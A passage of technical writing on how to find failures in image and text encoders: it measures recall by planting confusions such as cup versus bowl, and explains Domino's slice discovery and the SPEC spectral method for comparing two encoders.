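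Researchers can measure recall, the share of failures a search finds, by planting the failures themselves. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Domino* for slice discovery, the search for groups of inputs on which a classifier makes unusually many errors. They built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, and each setting had at least one known group of this kind. They created the groups by making a subclass rare in the training data, linking it to a misleading feature or giving it wrong labels. Their method, also called Domino, found 36% of the planted groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. It gave the group's exact name in 35% of the settings.

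A trained classifier may have weaknesses other than the planted one, and a method that finds one of those instead would appear to have failed. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also used simulated classifiers whose other errors were random.

A similar test could work for an encoder $f$. Let $T$ be a program that replaces "cup" with "bowl" in any caption, and define an altered encoder

$$\tilde f(x)=(1-\lambda)f(x)+\lambda f(T(x))$$

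Suppose caption $x$ mentions a cup, and caption $y$ is the same except that it says "bowl" instead. Altering the encoder multiplies the distance between their embeddings by $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda=1$ makes the embeddings identical and $\lambda=0.5$ halves the distance. An evaluator could plant 50 such confusions one at a time, run the search on each altered encoder, and count how many of the confusions appear among the named categories.

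Unusual distinctions, such as cup versus bowl, would make better planted failures than negation, because a language model might name negation from general knowledge and the unaltered encoder already confuses it. The evaluator should also record the step at which the search misses a planted failure. The corpus may have no suitable pair, the reference may confuse the same words, the pair may rank too low, or the language model may overlook the pattern, and each problem has a different remedy. The measured recall would probably be too high, since a single swapped word is easier to recognise than many natural failures. With 50 planted failures, it would also have a sampling error of up to 14 percentage points.

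*Symbal*'s benchmark of known caption errors shows that this kind of measurement is practical.

### Slice discovery

Slice discovery is also an alternative to comparing embeddings. Domino embeds a classifier's inputs with an encoder that handles both text and images, such as CLIP, then uses the classifier's predictions and the correct labels to find groups of nearby inputs with many errors. It describes each group with the text whose embedding fits it best. For example, classifiers that detect collapsed lungs often rely on the chest drains used to treat the condition, so they make frequent errors on patients without a drain.

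Slice discovery takes the correct answers from labels, so it can detect an error even if every available encoder confuses the inputs involved. It also doesn't need an input to have a matching partner in the corpus. But it requires a labelled dataset, which image generators and chatbots usually lack, and it can't find errors in a group that the dataset doesn't contain.

Domino also depends on an encoder to group inputs and name the groups. If that encoder gives shelves with few books and shelves with many books nearly the same embedding, Domino will have trouble separating them, even when the labels show that the classifier gets one kind wrong.

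### SPEC

Jalali and colleagues' method, Spectral Pairwise Embedding Comparison (SPEC), needs no labels and looks for whole groups instead of pairs. For $n$ inputs, it puts the similarities from each encoder into an $n\times n$ matrix and computes

$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{n}(K_1-K_2)$$

where $K_1$ comes from the first encoder and $K_2$ from the second. An entry is large and positive if the first encoder considers two inputs similar and the second doesn't. SPEC then computes the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$, the directions that the matrix only stretches or flips, along with their eigenvalues, which give the amount of stretching. Each eigenvector has one number per input. For a large positive eigenvalue, the inputs with the largest numbers form a group that the first encoder merges and the second separates.

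In the simplest case, the first encoder gives all $m$ members of a group a similarity of 1 with each other, the second gives them 0, and the encoders agree on everything else. The group's eigenvalue is then $(m-1)/n$, roughly its share of the dataset. Among 10,000 images, a group of 500 has an eigenvalue of about 0.05, and a single confused pair has 0.0001. SPEC is therefore good at finding large groups, while a pair search can find a confusion that occurs only once.

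The method's guarantee also weakens for small groups. Jalali and colleagues prove that the part of the eigenvector outside the group has a length of at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1^2+\varepsilon_2}}{\gamma}$$

where the whole eigenvector has length 1. Here $\varepsilon_1$ measures how similar the first encoder makes the group to the other inputs, $\varepsilon_2$ measures how strongly the second encoder still groups its members, and $\gamma$ is the gap between the group's eigenvalue and the largest one for the other inputs. In the simple case, $\varepsilon_1=0$ and $\varepsilon_2=1/n$. The limit is about 0.4 for the group of 500, so most of the eigenvector's weight must lie in the group. For a group of 100 the limit is about 2, which rules out nothing.

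SPEC is fast because it can get the same results without computing the full matrix. For two encoders that each output 768 numbers per input, it can use a 1,536 by 1,536 matrix instead. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs, rather than with the square of that number as in MultiMon.

SPEC can't determine which of two encoders' groupings is right, so a person still has to decide. In one test, Jalali and colleagues printed words over photographs from ten ImageNet categories. CLIP grouped the pictures by the printed word, while DINOv2 grouped them by what they showed. For object recognition, this is a clear weakness in CLIP. In other results, neither encoder is obviously at fault. On 10,000 sentences written by GPT-4o, CLIP grouped the sentences by the objects mentioned, while the text encoder RoBERTa grouped them by profession and gender.

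Like the pair search, it also misses inputs that both encoders confuse, because two inputs have an entry of zero in $\Lambda$ if both encoders give them a similarity of 1. Differences in scale can affect the results too, so Jalali and colleagues adjusted the similarity measures until the largest eigenvalues of the two encoders nearly matched.

They also used the method to repair CLIP, by training it to differ less from DINOv2. A simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings then identified 73.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, up from 67.2%, while one on DINOv2's embeddings reached 79.0%. But this training may also teach CLIP to make DINOv2's mistakes. A later search with DINOv2 as the reference would miss those mistakes, so checking the repaired encoder would require a different reference.
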